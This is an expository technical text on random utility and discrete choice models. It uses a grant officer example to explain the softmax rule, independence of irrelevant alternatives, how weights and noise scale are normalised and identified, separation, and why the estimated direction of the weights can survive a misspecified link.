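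If the value of an option with score v is e^(v/s), Luce's formula becomes the softmax rule:

P(option i) = e^(vᵢ/s) / (e^(v₁/s) + e^(v₂/s) + … + e^(vₙ/s))

Suppose project C, with 5 points of health benefit and 5 of nature benefit, is added to A and B. Its score is 20. With s = 1, the officer funds A with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. The odds of A against B are 2.72 to 1, as they were without C, because adding C reduces the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion.

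Economists would not use Luce's formula until it was connected to utility maximisation. McFadden credits Block and Marschak with proving in 1960 that there is always a random utility model that produces the formula, and A. Marley with a simpler proof that constructs the random terms. McFadden then showed that if the terms are independent and share one distribution, the formula holds only if that distribution is the largest extreme value distribution. He called it the Weibull distribution, a name that now usually refers to a different one.

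McFadden wanted to forecast how individual travellers would respond to new transport. The usual models in 1970 predicted flows between zones of a city from the zones' size and the travel time between them, and were of little use for a railway that did not yet exist. McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine that he tested his approach on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers before it opened and predicted that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden admits that his forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since the models overestimated people's willingness to walk to stations and their use of buses. The result is better evidence for modelling individual choices than for the exact distribution of the random terms.

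### Near-duplicate options

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's formula gives too much combined probability to options that people see as similar. McFadden illustrates the problem with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Suppose people are evenly split between the pony and either bicycle, and between the two bicycles. With all three available, the softmax rule gives each a probability of 1/3, so adding the second bicycle reduces the pony's share from 1/2 to 1/3. But someone who prefers a pony to a red bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to a blue one, so a more plausible result is 1/2 for the pony and 1/4 for each bicycle.

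Replacing the extreme-value terms with independent normal ones does not solve this. McFadden uses a result by Amos Tversky about every model in which choice probabilities depend only on the options' average scores. In such a model, if people choose the pony more often than the red bicycle when all three options are available, they must also choose the pony more often when each is paired with the blue bicycle. No set of average scores can produce the probabilities in the example, because people choose the pony 1/2 of the time and the red bicycle 1/4 of the time from the full menu, but choose each exactly half the time when the blue bicycle is the only alternative.

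The random terms for similar options need to be correlated. If the officer is unusually enthusiastic about clinics one day, two almost identical clinic proposals should both benefit. With strongly correlated terms, the two clinics mostly split the days on which she favours clinics, and a rival wetland project keeps its share of her choices. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, developed a practical method that allows such correlations, because they considered Luce's axiom "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". A random-weights model also makes the scores of similar options correlated, since a higher weight on health one day raises the scores of both clinics.

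These models were hard to use at first. McFadden wrote in 1976 that calculating the probabilities from correlated normal terms with more than four options took too much computation for standard estimation methods. The softmax rule needs only a few exponentials and a division.

### Two models that agree on every pair

Even when the random terms are independent, choices between pairs do not determine choices from larger menus. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, compared the usual extreme-value distribution with its mirror image, the smallest extreme value distribution. The usual distribution has a long right tail, so a project occasionally gets a large bonus, while the mirror image has a long left tail, so a project occasionally gets a large penalty.

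The two models give identical choice probabilities for pairs. Reversing the sign of both random terms turns e₂ − e₁ into e₁ − e₂, which has the same distribution because the terms are independent and identically distributed. Both models therefore have the logistic link, and we cannot distinguish them from data on pairs, however much we collect.

With three projects they differ. A fails to win if B beats it, if C beats it, or if both do. Adding the chances that B beats A and that C beats A counts the last case twice, so the probability that A wins is

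1 − P(B beats A) − P(C beats A) + P(both beat A)

With s = 1 and scores of 22, 21 and 20, the chance that B beats A is 0.269 and the chance that C beats A is 0.119 in both models. The chance that both beat A is 0.053 with the usual distribution and 0.090 with its mirror image. Choices between pairs never reveal this last number. The resulting probabilities are:

| Project | Score | Largest extreme value | Smallest extreme value |
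|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 0.665 | 0.702 |
| B | 21 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| C | 20 | 0.090 | 0.053 |

In the mirror-image model, adding C raises the odds of A against B from 2.72 to about 2.87, so independence from irrelevant alternatives fails even though the random terms are independent. Carson and colleagues therefore reject the common view that independent, identically distributed random terms are enough to produce Luce's axiom. Under the softmax rule, an analyst with a very large menu can estimate the weights consistently from only the chosen option and a random sample of the others. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* shows that this shortcut fails in the mirror-image model because the axiom does not hold.

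The gap widens as menus grow. In an example with five pairs of running shoes, replacing the usual distribution with its mirror image lowers the least attractive pair's share of sales from 7.6 to 3.2 per cent and raises the most attractive pair's share from 43.7 to 52.7 per cent. Independent normal terms give shares in between, so even logit and probit agree less closely on a menu of five.

The usual distribution makes sense if the officer's private information about projects consists mostly of hidden strengths, but the mirror image may fit better if it consists mostly of hidden flaws. Carson and colleagues found that the mirror image fitted better than the usual distribution in all six datasets they took from econometrics textbooks and well-known papers, and better than normally distributed terms in five. They do not claim that the mirror image is generally preferable, and six familiar datasets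 could not establish that.

An observer who studies only pairs doesn't have to choose between the models, because both give the same F. The choice becomes necessary when the observer uses weights estimated from pairs to forecast which of five shortlisted projects the officer will pick, and the wrong model could more than double the predicted chance that the officer picks the weakest one.

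## When the link is known: scaled weights and the choice of a normalisation

An observer who knows the link F can invert P = F(w·d/s). Because F is strictly increasing, each probability corresponds to exactly one value of w·d/s, and enough of these values determine w/s.

### Inverting the link

Write β for the scaled weights w/s. Applying the inverse of F to both sides of the formula gives

F⁻¹(P) = β·d

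This is a linear equation in the entries of β, and the observer knows everything else in it. With m attributes, m pairs give m equations, which have exactly one solution if no pair's difference can be built by scaling and adding the others. More pairs aren't needed to find β, but they can show that the model is wrong if their equations conflict with the first m.

Suppose a very long record shows that the grant officer funds the first project with probability 0.731 when d = (1, −2), and with the same probability when d = (0, 1). The inverse of the logistic link is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), and ln(0.731/0.269) is 1. So

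β₁ − 2β₂ = 1
β₂ = 1

and β = (3, 1).

The differences must span the attribute space. If they don't, some nonzero vector h is perpendicular to every d in the record, and β and β + h imply the same probabilities. For example, if the only difference in the record is (1, −2), we can add any multiple of h = (2, 1) to β, so (3, 1), (5, 2) and (1, 0) all fit. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves both halves of the result for the logistic link, as part of a method for tailoring language models to a user's choices.

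Choices of this kind can identify at most β, because every probability depends on w and s only through β. Bierlaire cautions that the scale still exists even when it is unidentified, and that analysts need to remember this when they apply the model in a specific context. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, cites a published study of travel choices in which specialists overlooked this limit on identification and treated the noise variance in a two-option probit model as one more parameter to estimate.

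A finite record gives the observer only estimates of the two probabilities. Twenty days on each pair would give standard errors of about 1.1 for the scaled health weight and 0.5 for the scaled nature weight. Two thousand days on each would reduce them to 0.11 and 0.05.

### Four ways to write the same answer

Having found β, the observer still has to report some w and some s. Four common conventions give:

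| Convention | w | s | Score difference at (1, −2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale is 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Weights sum to 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.731 |
| Weights have length 1 | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.731 |
| Health weight is 1 | (1, 0.333) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.731 |

All four rows describe the same officer. The 0.25 in the second row is her noise as a share of her total weight, not a measure of how consistent she is. If the agency starts recording health from 0 to 100, her scaled weights become (0.3, 1), which sum to 1.3, and the same convention gives s = 0.77 even though her choices haven't changed.

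A normalisation must pick exactly one representative. Setting s to 1 and also making the weights sum to 1 is one condition too many, because the scaled weights would then have to sum to 1, and the officer's sum to 4. Shen and colleagues rescale attribute differences so that no entry exceeds 1 in size. They point out that if the weights also summed to 1 and s were 1, the logistic link could only produce probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. The model would then not fit a decisive user, so they fix the sum of the weights and estimate s.

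A normalisation with too few conditions can be harder to notice. Bunch studies probit models with several options and correlated random terms. One convention for three options gives the first two terms a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, and gives the third an independent term with variance v. Choices depend only on differences between the terms. The difference between the first two terms has variance 2(1 − r), and the difference between either of them and the third has variance 1 + v. Since the overall scale is arbitrary, the data can determine only the ratio of these two variances. The model with r = 0 and v = 1 is therefore indistinguishable from the one with r = 0.2 and v = 0.6, once the weights are rescaled to match. The convention appeared in a 1979 work by Daganzo, and a simulation study used it before Dansie pointed out the problem in 1985. Counting parameters would not have revealed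 the problem, and Bunch instead recommends checking that the identifiable quantities determine a single set of reported parameters.

### Which quantities depend on the convention

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a test for separating facts about the agent from products of the normalisation. The test groups together all the parameter values that satisfy the model's assumptions and imply the same choice probabilities. For the officer, one group contains (3, 1) with s = 1, (6, 2) with s = 2, and every other set of values obtained by multiplying all three numbers by the same positive constant. A quantity can be identified only if it is constant within each group. If it were 3 at one member of a group and 5 at another, both members would fit the data equally well, and even unlimited data could not show which value was right.

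A quantity must pass the test to be learnable from choices, but passing is not enough. The ratio of the officer's weights passes because it is constant within each group, yet an observer who sees only choices between projects A and B can't learn it, because one pair does not span the attribute space.

Adding 100 points to every project's score also leaves every choice unchanged, so such shifts belong in the groups too, unless the observer assumes that the score has no constant term. The next table applies both changes to projects A and B.

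| Quantity | w = (3, 1), s = 1 | w = (6, 2), s = 2 | w = (3, 1), s = 1, plus 100 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health weight ÷ nature weight | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of funding A | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Marginal effect of A's health benefit | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| A's score | 22 | 44 | 122 |
| A's lead in score points | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A's lead in points of nature benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's lead as a percentage of B's score | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

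The marginal effect is the rate at which the probability rises as A's health benefit increases. It equals the slope of F at w·d/s, here 0.197, times the scaled health weight. Adding 0.01 points to A's health benefit raises the probability by about 0.006. Doubling both w and s changes neither factor, so the marginal effect passes the test.

A's score and its lead in score points fail the test because they double when w and s double. The percentage lead stays the same under that doubling but changes when a constant is added to the scores. Gao illustrates the problem with a rise in temperature from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000 per cent in Celsius, 53 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 per cent in Kelvin. Percentage changes in welfare have the same fault when the zero point of welfare is arbitrary. The 4.8 per cent lead would pass the test if an observer assumed that the officer's score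 has no constant, but no choice between projects could support or contradict that assumption.

Dividing A's lead by the nature weight expresses the lead in points of nature benefit and cancels the common multiple. Gao finds the same for money in a standard logit model of demand. If each extra dollar is worth the same to consumers, the change in their welfare in dollars is the same under every normalisation, because the noise scale cancels against the weight on price. The level of their welfare and the percentage change in it both depend on the normalisation.

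### When the fixed weight is near zero

The conventions are equally good for identification where they apply, but fixing one weight at 1 can cause trouble in estimation. Suppose two officers hardly care about nature, with weights (3, 0.01) and (3, 0.001) and s = 1 for both. Fixing the nature weight at 1 turns these into (300, 1) and (3000, 1). The officers now look very different, although the directions of their weights differ by less than a fifth of a degree. Even on a pair of projects whose nature benefits differ by 10 points, their probabilities of funding the first project differ by at most about 0.02.

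An officer with weights (3, −0.001) behaves almost like the second of these two, but no positive multiple of her weights has a nature weight of 1. If −1 is also allowed, her weights become (3000, −1), on a separate branch of the parameter space. An officer who gives nature no weight still can't be represented. Under the unit-length convention, the weights of all these officers are close together, near (1, 0).

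The distortion also affects confidence intervals. Suppose the scaled health weight is known to be 3, and the estimated nature weight is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. The 95 per cent interval for the nature weight runs from about −0.29 to 0.49. Now rescale the weights so that nature is fixed at 1, or at −1 if its true sign is negative. The health weight is then at least 6 if nature's sign is positive and at least 10 if it is negative, with no upper limit in either case.

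Proofs that an estimator converges often require a bounded parameter space, so analysts assume that no normalised weight exceeds some limit. If the nature weight is fixed at 1 and the limit is 100, this assumption excludes every officer whose nature weight is less than a hundredth of her health weight. Gao calls this "a substantive restriction masquerading as a regularity condition". Scaling the weight vector to length 1 avoids the assumption, because it already bounds every weight. An observer who prefers to fix one weight should at least choose the weight of an attribute that clearly matters to the agent.

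### What the frequencies add

If the officer never erred, her choices on the pairs (1, −2) and (0, 1) would show only that her nature weight is positive and that her health weight is more than twice as large. Because she sometimes errs, the rate at which she funds the lower-scoring project in each pair shows that her health weight is exactly three times her nature weight.

The observer can convert these frequencies into score gaps only by assuming a link. The probit link would turn the same probabilities into smaller scaled weights. Their ratio would still be 3 here, but in other cases a wrong link can change the ratio.

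Ge and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite samples. The observer knows F completely, including its spread, and picks the weights ŵ that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. Let Σ be the average of the matrix ddᵀ over the n recorded pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated score differences for the recorded pairs. Because of the square root on the right, halving the bound takes four times as many choices. To get a similar bound on the error in the weights themselves, the recorded differences must vary by some minimum amount in every direction. The theorem extends an earlier result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for the Bradley–Terry model.

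It also requires F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) to stay above some positive number for every z. For the logistic link, this expression equals F(z)³(1 − F(z)), which shrinks towards zero at both extremes. The logistic link therefore meets the condition only if the score differences are bounded, as they are here, because attributes run from 0 to 1 and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A bound makes sense because a nearly certain choice reveals little about the size of the gap. With s = 1, the agent makes about one error in 3,000 choices when the gap is 8 points and about one in 160,000 when it is 12, so a record of a few hundred choices would probably look the same for both.

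The same authors used pairs in which one project is better on every attribute for their impossibility result on error-free answers. They attribute the contrast to the noise model, because with a known F each probability on such a pair constrains the weights. The constraint can be weak. In the earlier example with s = 5 and d = (2, 3), two very different officers fund the first project 86 and 90 per cent of the time, and an observer would need about 640 choices to tell them apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction.

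Noise makes it harder to achieve the other goal, predicting which project has the higher score. Ge and colleagues show that if F is continuous at zero, as the logistic and normal links are, no observer can do this efficiently for every possible source of pairs, because the source might supply only near-ties. With s = 1 and a gap of 0.01 points, the agent chooses the better project 50.25 per cent of the time, and an observer would need more than 100,000 repetitions to identify that project with 95 per cent confidence.

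Real agents are also unlikely to err often enough on one-sided pairs for the frequencies to be useful. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, expected people always to choose a bundle with more of every good, and described experimenters designing their comparisons to avoid such cases. If the officer always funds the better project on a one-sided pair, P is 1 and F⁻¹(P) is infinite. The worked pair (0, 1) is one-sided, because the first project is better for nature and no worse for health. The observer could replace it with projects A and B, where d = (2, −5). The probability is again 0.731, and the equations again give (3, 1). But the two differences now point in nearly the same direction, so with twenty days on each pair the standard error of the scaled health weight rises from 1.1 to 2.7.

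### Comparing score differences without a formula for F

Probabilities can justify comparisons of score differences even if the observer has no formula for the link. Davidson and Marschak define a utility function u by the requirement that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives conditions under which such a function exists. Davidson and Marschak assume that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1. They then state Debreu's conditions as follows:

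- If P(b, a) ≥ q ≥ P(c, a), some option d has P(d, a) = q, so the set of options has no gaps.
- If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This is the quadruple condition.
- P(a, c) depends continuously on P(a, b) and P(b, c).

The quadruple condition follows from the definition of u. If u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), then adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Debreu showed that the quadruple condition, together with the other two conditions, is also sufficient for u to exist. The function is unique up to a linear transformation, so the observer can choose only its zero and its unit. The ratio of two utility differences does not depend on either choice, so it is a fact about the agent.

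The grant officer funds the first project 73.1 per cent of the time at both (1, −2) and (0, 1). Equal probabilities imply equal score gaps, so w₁ − 2w₂ = w₂ and w₁/w₂ = 3, whatever the shape of F. The observer needs F only to express the gaps in units of noise.

This argument assumes that the same F and the same s apply to every pair. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) objects that models such as Debreu's ignore how different the options are and impose strong transitivity. Strong transitivity means that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The paper's own model allows for varying degrees of difference between options. If the officer finds (0, 1) easy to judge because the projects differ on only one attribute, she might fund the first 95 per cent of the time. An observer who applied the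 logistic link with the usual s would then estimate scaled weights of (6.9, 2.9) and a ratio of 2.3.

### When no choice contradicts another

Davidson and Marschak need their assumption that no probability is 0 or 1. They quote an adage from the study of perception that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". Someone who always prefers six cents to five also always prefers thousands of dollars to nothing, but it would be absurd to conclude that the two gaps in utility are equal. The same problem can arise in a short record, where an agent may choose the same option every time even if the true probabilities are moderate.

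Suppose the record contains only two choices, in which the officer funded the first project at (1, −2) and the second at (1, −4). Under the logistic link, an officer with scaled weights c × (3, 1) makes each of these choices with probability F(c), so the record has probability F(c)². This is 0.53 when c is 1, 0.78 when c is 2 and 0.99 when c is 5. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as c grows but never reaches it, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. Statisticians call this separation. It occurs whenever some set of weights gives the chosen option the higher score in every recorded pair, because multiplying those weights by a larger number makes every choice more probable.

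The weights grow without limit because the convention fixes s at 1. If the observer instead fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, the weights stay finite and s tends to zero on the same record. Fixing s is therefore a poor convention when the noise seems to vanish, just as fixing the nature weight is a poor convention when that weight seems to vanish.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when gradient descent, which improves the fit in small steps, fits a logistic model to separated data, the weights keep growing in length while their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. Among weights of length 1, those in this direction make the smallest score lead of any chosen option as large as possible. In the example, this direction is (3, 1), which matches the officer's own weights only because her two score gaps happen to be the same size. If the second pair had been (1,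 −5) instead of (1, −4), she would have made the same choice, but the estimated ratio would have converged to 3.5. The recorded choices would have fitted any ratio between 2 and 5.

The problem can arise even when some choices are inconsistent. Suppose the officer sees each of the worked pairs on five days. She funds the first project four times out of five at (1, −2) and all five times at (0, 1). The result at (0, 1) would happen about 21 per cent of the time. Fitting these choices keeps β₁ − 2β₂ at ln 4, or about 1.39, while the estimated nature weight, β₂, grows without limit. The estimate of β₁ therefore also grows without limit, and the estimated ratio β₁/β₂ approaches 2, although her true ratio is 3.

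Analysts usually get a finite answer by adding a penalty on large weights or, equivalently, a prior distribution that favours small ones. The next table reports the most probable weights for the earlier record of two choices, at (1, −2) and (1, −4), when each scaled weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Scaled weights | Length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
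| 1 | (0.22, 0.23) | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| 10 | (6.2, 2.2) | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 | (17.4, 5.9) | 18.3 | 2.9 |

The choices are the same in every row, so the differences in length come entirely from the prior. The tightest prior also changes the direction enough that the estimated weights favour the wrong project at (1, −2). As the prior widens, the ratio approaches its limit of 3, but the length keeps growing.

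Shen and colleagues use priors on both the weights and the noise scale. They infer how much a user values each of several qualities in a text, then blend language models that each specialise in one quality. One of their tasks has 29 qualities, whose weights sum to 1 and so can vary in 28 independent directions. Ten comparisons give direct information about at most ten of these directions, so the prior has to supply the rest. In simulations with ten comparisons, 90 per cent intervals for w/s contained the true value 88.9 per cent of the time. But the simulated users were drawn from the prior that the method assumed, so this result gives little reassurance about users whom that prior describes badly.

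In the main experiments, which used language models to simulate users, the inferred weights varied less across samples of choices than maximum-likelihood weights did. This did not make them more useful, because the simulated users often preferred texts from blends built with the maximum-likelihood weights.

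## When the assumed link is wrong: why the direction can survive

Suppose the grant officer's choices follow the logistic link with scaled weights of (3, 1), but the analyst assumes the probit link. The record contains two pairs, each repeated so often that the analyst knows the probabilities exactly. The officer funds the first project with probability 0.953 when d = (1, 0) and 0.731 when d = (1, −2). The inverse of the normal curve turns these into 1.670 and 0.616, so the analyst solves

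b₁ = 1.670
b₁ − 2b₂ = 0.616

and gets weights of (1.670, 0.527). We would expect them to be smaller than (3, 1), because the two links use different units. But their ratio is 3.17, not 3, and more data on these pairs would not correct it. Nor does the fit give any warning, since two weights can reproduce any two probabilities.

The true score gaps are 3 and 1. Fitting a probit shrinks the larger gap by a factor of 1.80 and the smaller one by 1.62. The analyst calculates the nature weight from the difference between the gaps, which shrinks by a factor of 1.90, so the nature weight is too low relative to the health weight. The direction is off by less than a degree, but at d = (1, −3.1) the fitted weights give the first project the higher score, while the officer usually funds the second.

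Other mistakes about the link cause larger errors. If the officer tosses a coin on one day in ten and follows the logistic link on the rest, a logit analysis of the same two pairs gives a ratio of 3.27. The same problem can arise when developers tune language models to people's preferences. They usually assume a logistic link, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards.

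Yet the earlier pairs, (1, −2) and (0, 1), give a ratio of exactly 3 with either link. So whether the direction survives depends on which attribute differences are in the record.

### The theorem of Li and Duan

Suppose some process draws the pairs at random, and let y be 1 if the officer funds the first project and 0 if she funds the second. The analyst chooses the weights v that minimise the average of a loss L(v·d, y). In a logit or probit analysis, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the actual choice. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that v converges to a multiple of the true weights w, even if the assumed link is wrong, under three main conditions:

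- The loss is convex in v·d, which means that the loss at an average of several values is never higher than the average of their losses.
- The expected loss has a minimum at finite weights.
- For every v, the mean of v·d given w·d is a linear function of w·d.

The logit, probit and squared-error losses are all convex. The second condition fails for a logit analysis if the officer never errs, which is the separation problem again.

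The theorem had two forerunners. David Brillinger showed in 1982 that least squares recovers the direction when the attributes are normally distributed. Ruud's *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (1983) gave the linear-mean condition for maximum-likelihood estimates of choice models.

The proof is short. We can assume that d has mean zero, because the analyst can shuffle the order of the projects within each pair, and swapping a pair along with its recorded choice leaves the logit or probit loss unchanged. The linear function in the third condition then has no constant term, so for any v there is a number c such that

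E(v·d | w·d) = c(w·d)

Now group together all the pairs with the same score difference z. The officer funds the first project with the same probability in every pair in the group, so her choice carries no further information about d. The mean of v·d is therefore cz both among the pairs where she funded the first project and among those where she funded the second. Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function, gives

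E[L(v·d, y) | z, y] ≥ L(cz, y)

The right side is the analyst's loss from the weights cw. Averaging over all groups and choices shows that, for any weights v, some multiple cw of the officer's own weights has an expected loss no higher than that of v. If the minimum is unique, as it is for logit and probit when the differences span the attribute space, it must therefore be a multiple of w. The multiple is positive if F is increasing, because a small step from zero in the direction of w makes the officer's usual choices more probable.

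The proof's only assumption about the true link is that the choice probability depends on d through w·d alone. The proof fails if some kinds of pair are noisier than others with the same score difference.

### What the linear-mean condition requires

The condition restricts the pairs in the record, not the officer's noise. The record that misled the probit analyst violates it. There, the nature difference is −2 when the score difference is 1, so a linear function with no constant would make it −6 when the score difference is 3, but it is 0. If the record contains only the pairs (1, −2) and (0, 1), the score difference is always 1, or −1 if the order is reversed. The average d at −1 is the negative of the average at 1, so the two lie on a line through zero and the condition holds.

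In general, the distribution of d has to be balanced around w. Suppose the differences are equally likely to point in every direction, whatever their length. Each d then has an equally likely mirror image across the line through w, with the same score difference. Their components perpendicular to w cancel, so the average d at any score difference is w scaled in proportion to that score difference.

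Stretching or rotating such a distribution produces an elliptical one, and the condition still holds because these changes preserve straight lines. Goldstein, Minsker and Wei (2016), in *Structured signal recovery from non-linear and heavy-tailed measurements*, define an elliptical vector as a random length multiplied by a linear transformation of a random point on a sphere, and prove that its conditional means are linear. The normal distribution is the best-known case, but the random length can have much heavier tails than it does in that case.

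Many ordinary records are not elliptical. If the health and nature differences are independent, only normal distributions qualify. Skewed attributes, such as the number of patients a project would treat, are a problem even though the difference between two projects drawn from the same pool is symmetric. Most of these differences are small and a few are enormous, so very large score differences come almost entirely from patient numbers. The average difference in patient numbers then rises faster than linearly with the score difference. Attributes with only a few possible values are not elliptical either, because their differences leave gaps and corners in the distribution.

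Ruud himself called the assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Stoker (1984), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, took this as a reason to look for methods that work with other distributions.

*On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data* (2013) proves that, under its conditions, the mean is approximately linear for most possible weight vectors when the number of attributes is large. This offers some reassurance for agents who weigh many attributes, but "most" counts all directions equally. An officer who looks at only two attributes out of fifty has an unusual weight vector, and if those two take few values and are independent of the rest, the other 48 do not make her score differences any closer to normal. Even so, the paper also notes that the error from an approximately correct model usually becomes visible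 once the sample is large enough relative to the number of attributes.

### Least squares with normal attribute differences

The normal case is easy to calculate, even for a crude straight-line model. Let y now be 1 if the officer funds the first project and −1 if she funds the second, and fit y by v·d with ordinary least squares. If the health and nature differences are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the fitted weights converge to the average of yd.

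Let u be w scaled to length 1, which is (0.949, 0.316) for the officer. Split each difference into a part along u and a part r perpendicular to it:

d = gu + r, where g = u·d

For normal differences, r is independent of g and has mean zero. The officer's choice depends on d only through g, so the average of yr is zero, and

E(yd) = μu, where μ = E(yg)

The fitted weights therefore have the right direction, and the link affects only their length μ. With the logistic link and s = 1, μ is about 0.70 and the weights converge to (0.66, 0.22). If she never errs, μ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and they converge to (0.76, 0.25). The ratio of the two weights is 3 in both cases. If the differences are correlated, multiplying the average of yd by the inverse of the differences' covariance matrix restores the direction.

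*The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2015) derives the same multiple μ and shows that, with n choices and m attributes, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n), as in ordinary linear regression. It also points out that least squares still works when there is no noise, whereas the usual theory for maximum likelihood fails when the noise is small compared with the scores.

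Ignoring the link need not make the estimated direction less precise. In *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions*, Shao, Cook and Weisberg (2010) prove this for continuous outcomes, under the linear-mean condition and some technical assumptions. With a large sample, an analyst who ignores the link can estimate the direction as precisely as one who knows the full distribution of the outcome. Their method improves a least-squares estimate in a single step. They conjecture that no estimator can match this precision if the linear-mean condition fails.

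### What the analyst loses

The length of the fitted weight vector depends on the spread of the attribute differences as well as on the officer. In the least-squares example, doubling that spread would reduce the fitted weights by about 45 per cent, even though her values and noise would be unchanged. Two analysts with different records of her choices would therefore agree about the direction of her weights but disagree about their length. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) gives an explicit formula for the multiple when a probit-like model has the wrong link, but using it requires the true link, which the analyst does not know.

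The choice probabilities are unreliable too. At d = (2, 0), the least-squares line gives a fitted y of 1.32, which corresponds to a probability of 116 per cent. The sign of the fitted score difference is still right for every pair, so the analyst can say which project the officer usually funds but not how often.

Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, measured the change in length by simulation. For each of four noise distributions with the same variance, he generated 100 samples of 3,000 choices and fitted a logit model to each sample. The choices depended on two independent normal attributes, each with a weight of 1. The table also gives the marginal effect of the first attribute, averaged over the sample.

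| True noise | Mean fitted weight | Average marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.005 | 0.128 |
| Normal | 0.956 | 0.126 |
| Two values only | 0.835 | 0.121 |
| t with 6 degrees of freedom | 1.028 | 0.130 |

The weight falls by a sixth in the third row, while the marginal effect hardly changes. Cramer attributes even that small decline to the wrong link, but the true average effect for two-valued noise is itself 0.121. The fitted effect matches it because a logit fit makes the average of (y − P̂)d zero, where P̂ is the fitted probability and y is again 0 or 1. When d is normal, this makes the fitted and true average effects equal. However, the simulations provide little evidence about the direction, because Cramer gave the two attributes equal weights and identical distributions, and symmetry alone would have kept the ratio at 1.

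Standard errors may also be wrong, because the usual formula assumes that the fitted model is true. Li and Duan show how to correct tests of hypotheses that don't depend on the scale, such as w₁ − 3w₂ = 0, which holds for every multiple of (3, 1). If the attributes have an elliptical distribution, the usual covariance matrix for such a test is wrong by a single constant factor, and dividing the test statistic by that constant corrects it in large samples.

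Many analysts use Huber–White standard errors, which estimate the sampling variation without assuming that the fitted model is right. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, sees little justification for this in choice models, since a wrong model usually makes the estimates converge to the wrong values. That objection applies to the length of the weight vector, but not to the ratios between weights when the linear-mean condition holds, because these still converge to the right values.

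### How large the error can be

When the linear-mean condition fails, the error depends on the pairs and the fitted model. The next table gives the weight ratio an analyst would find with unlimited data from an officer whose choices follow the logistic link with w = (3, 1) and s = 1.

| Attribute differences in the record | Ratio from a probit fit | Ratio from least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and normal, with equal spread | 3 | 3 |
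| (1, −2) and (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) and (1, −2) | 3.17 | 4.09 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 3.57 | 8.52 |

In the last row each attribute difference has only one size, as in a survey that describes every project as high or low on each attribute. The score differences are 4 and 2, and the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.881. The effect of nature appears only as the gap between these two probabilities, which is small because the logistic curve is flattening out. A straight line does not flatten, so least squares fits the small gap with a small nature weight. The probit curve does flatten, though not by quite the right amount, and its error is much smaller.

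Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, limit the error of least squares for any link. Let θ be the angle between the fitted and true weights, for attribute differences that are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Then

sin²θ ≤ (ν²/(1 − ν²)) × ((1 − R²)/R²)

whenever the right side is below 1. Here R² is the share of the variance in choices that the fitted line explains. The other quantity, ν², measures how far the linear-mean condition fails. To find it, take a weighted sum v·d, calculate how much of its variance comes from the departure of its conditional mean from a straight line, and then choose the v that makes this share largest. If the condition holds, ν² is zero and so is the angle.

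Their worked example happens to use the grant officer's direction. The health and nature differences each run from −1 to 1 and are spread evenly over the resulting square. When the officer's score difference is between −2 and 2, the nature difference averages zero. Above 2, the pairs lie in one corner of the square, and the average nature difference rises to 1 as the score difference reaches 4. This bend gives ν² = 2/27, the largest value for any weights on this square. The bound allows an error of up to 8.1 degrees when R² is 0.8, 16.4 degrees when it is 0.5 and 34.4 degrees when it is 0.2.

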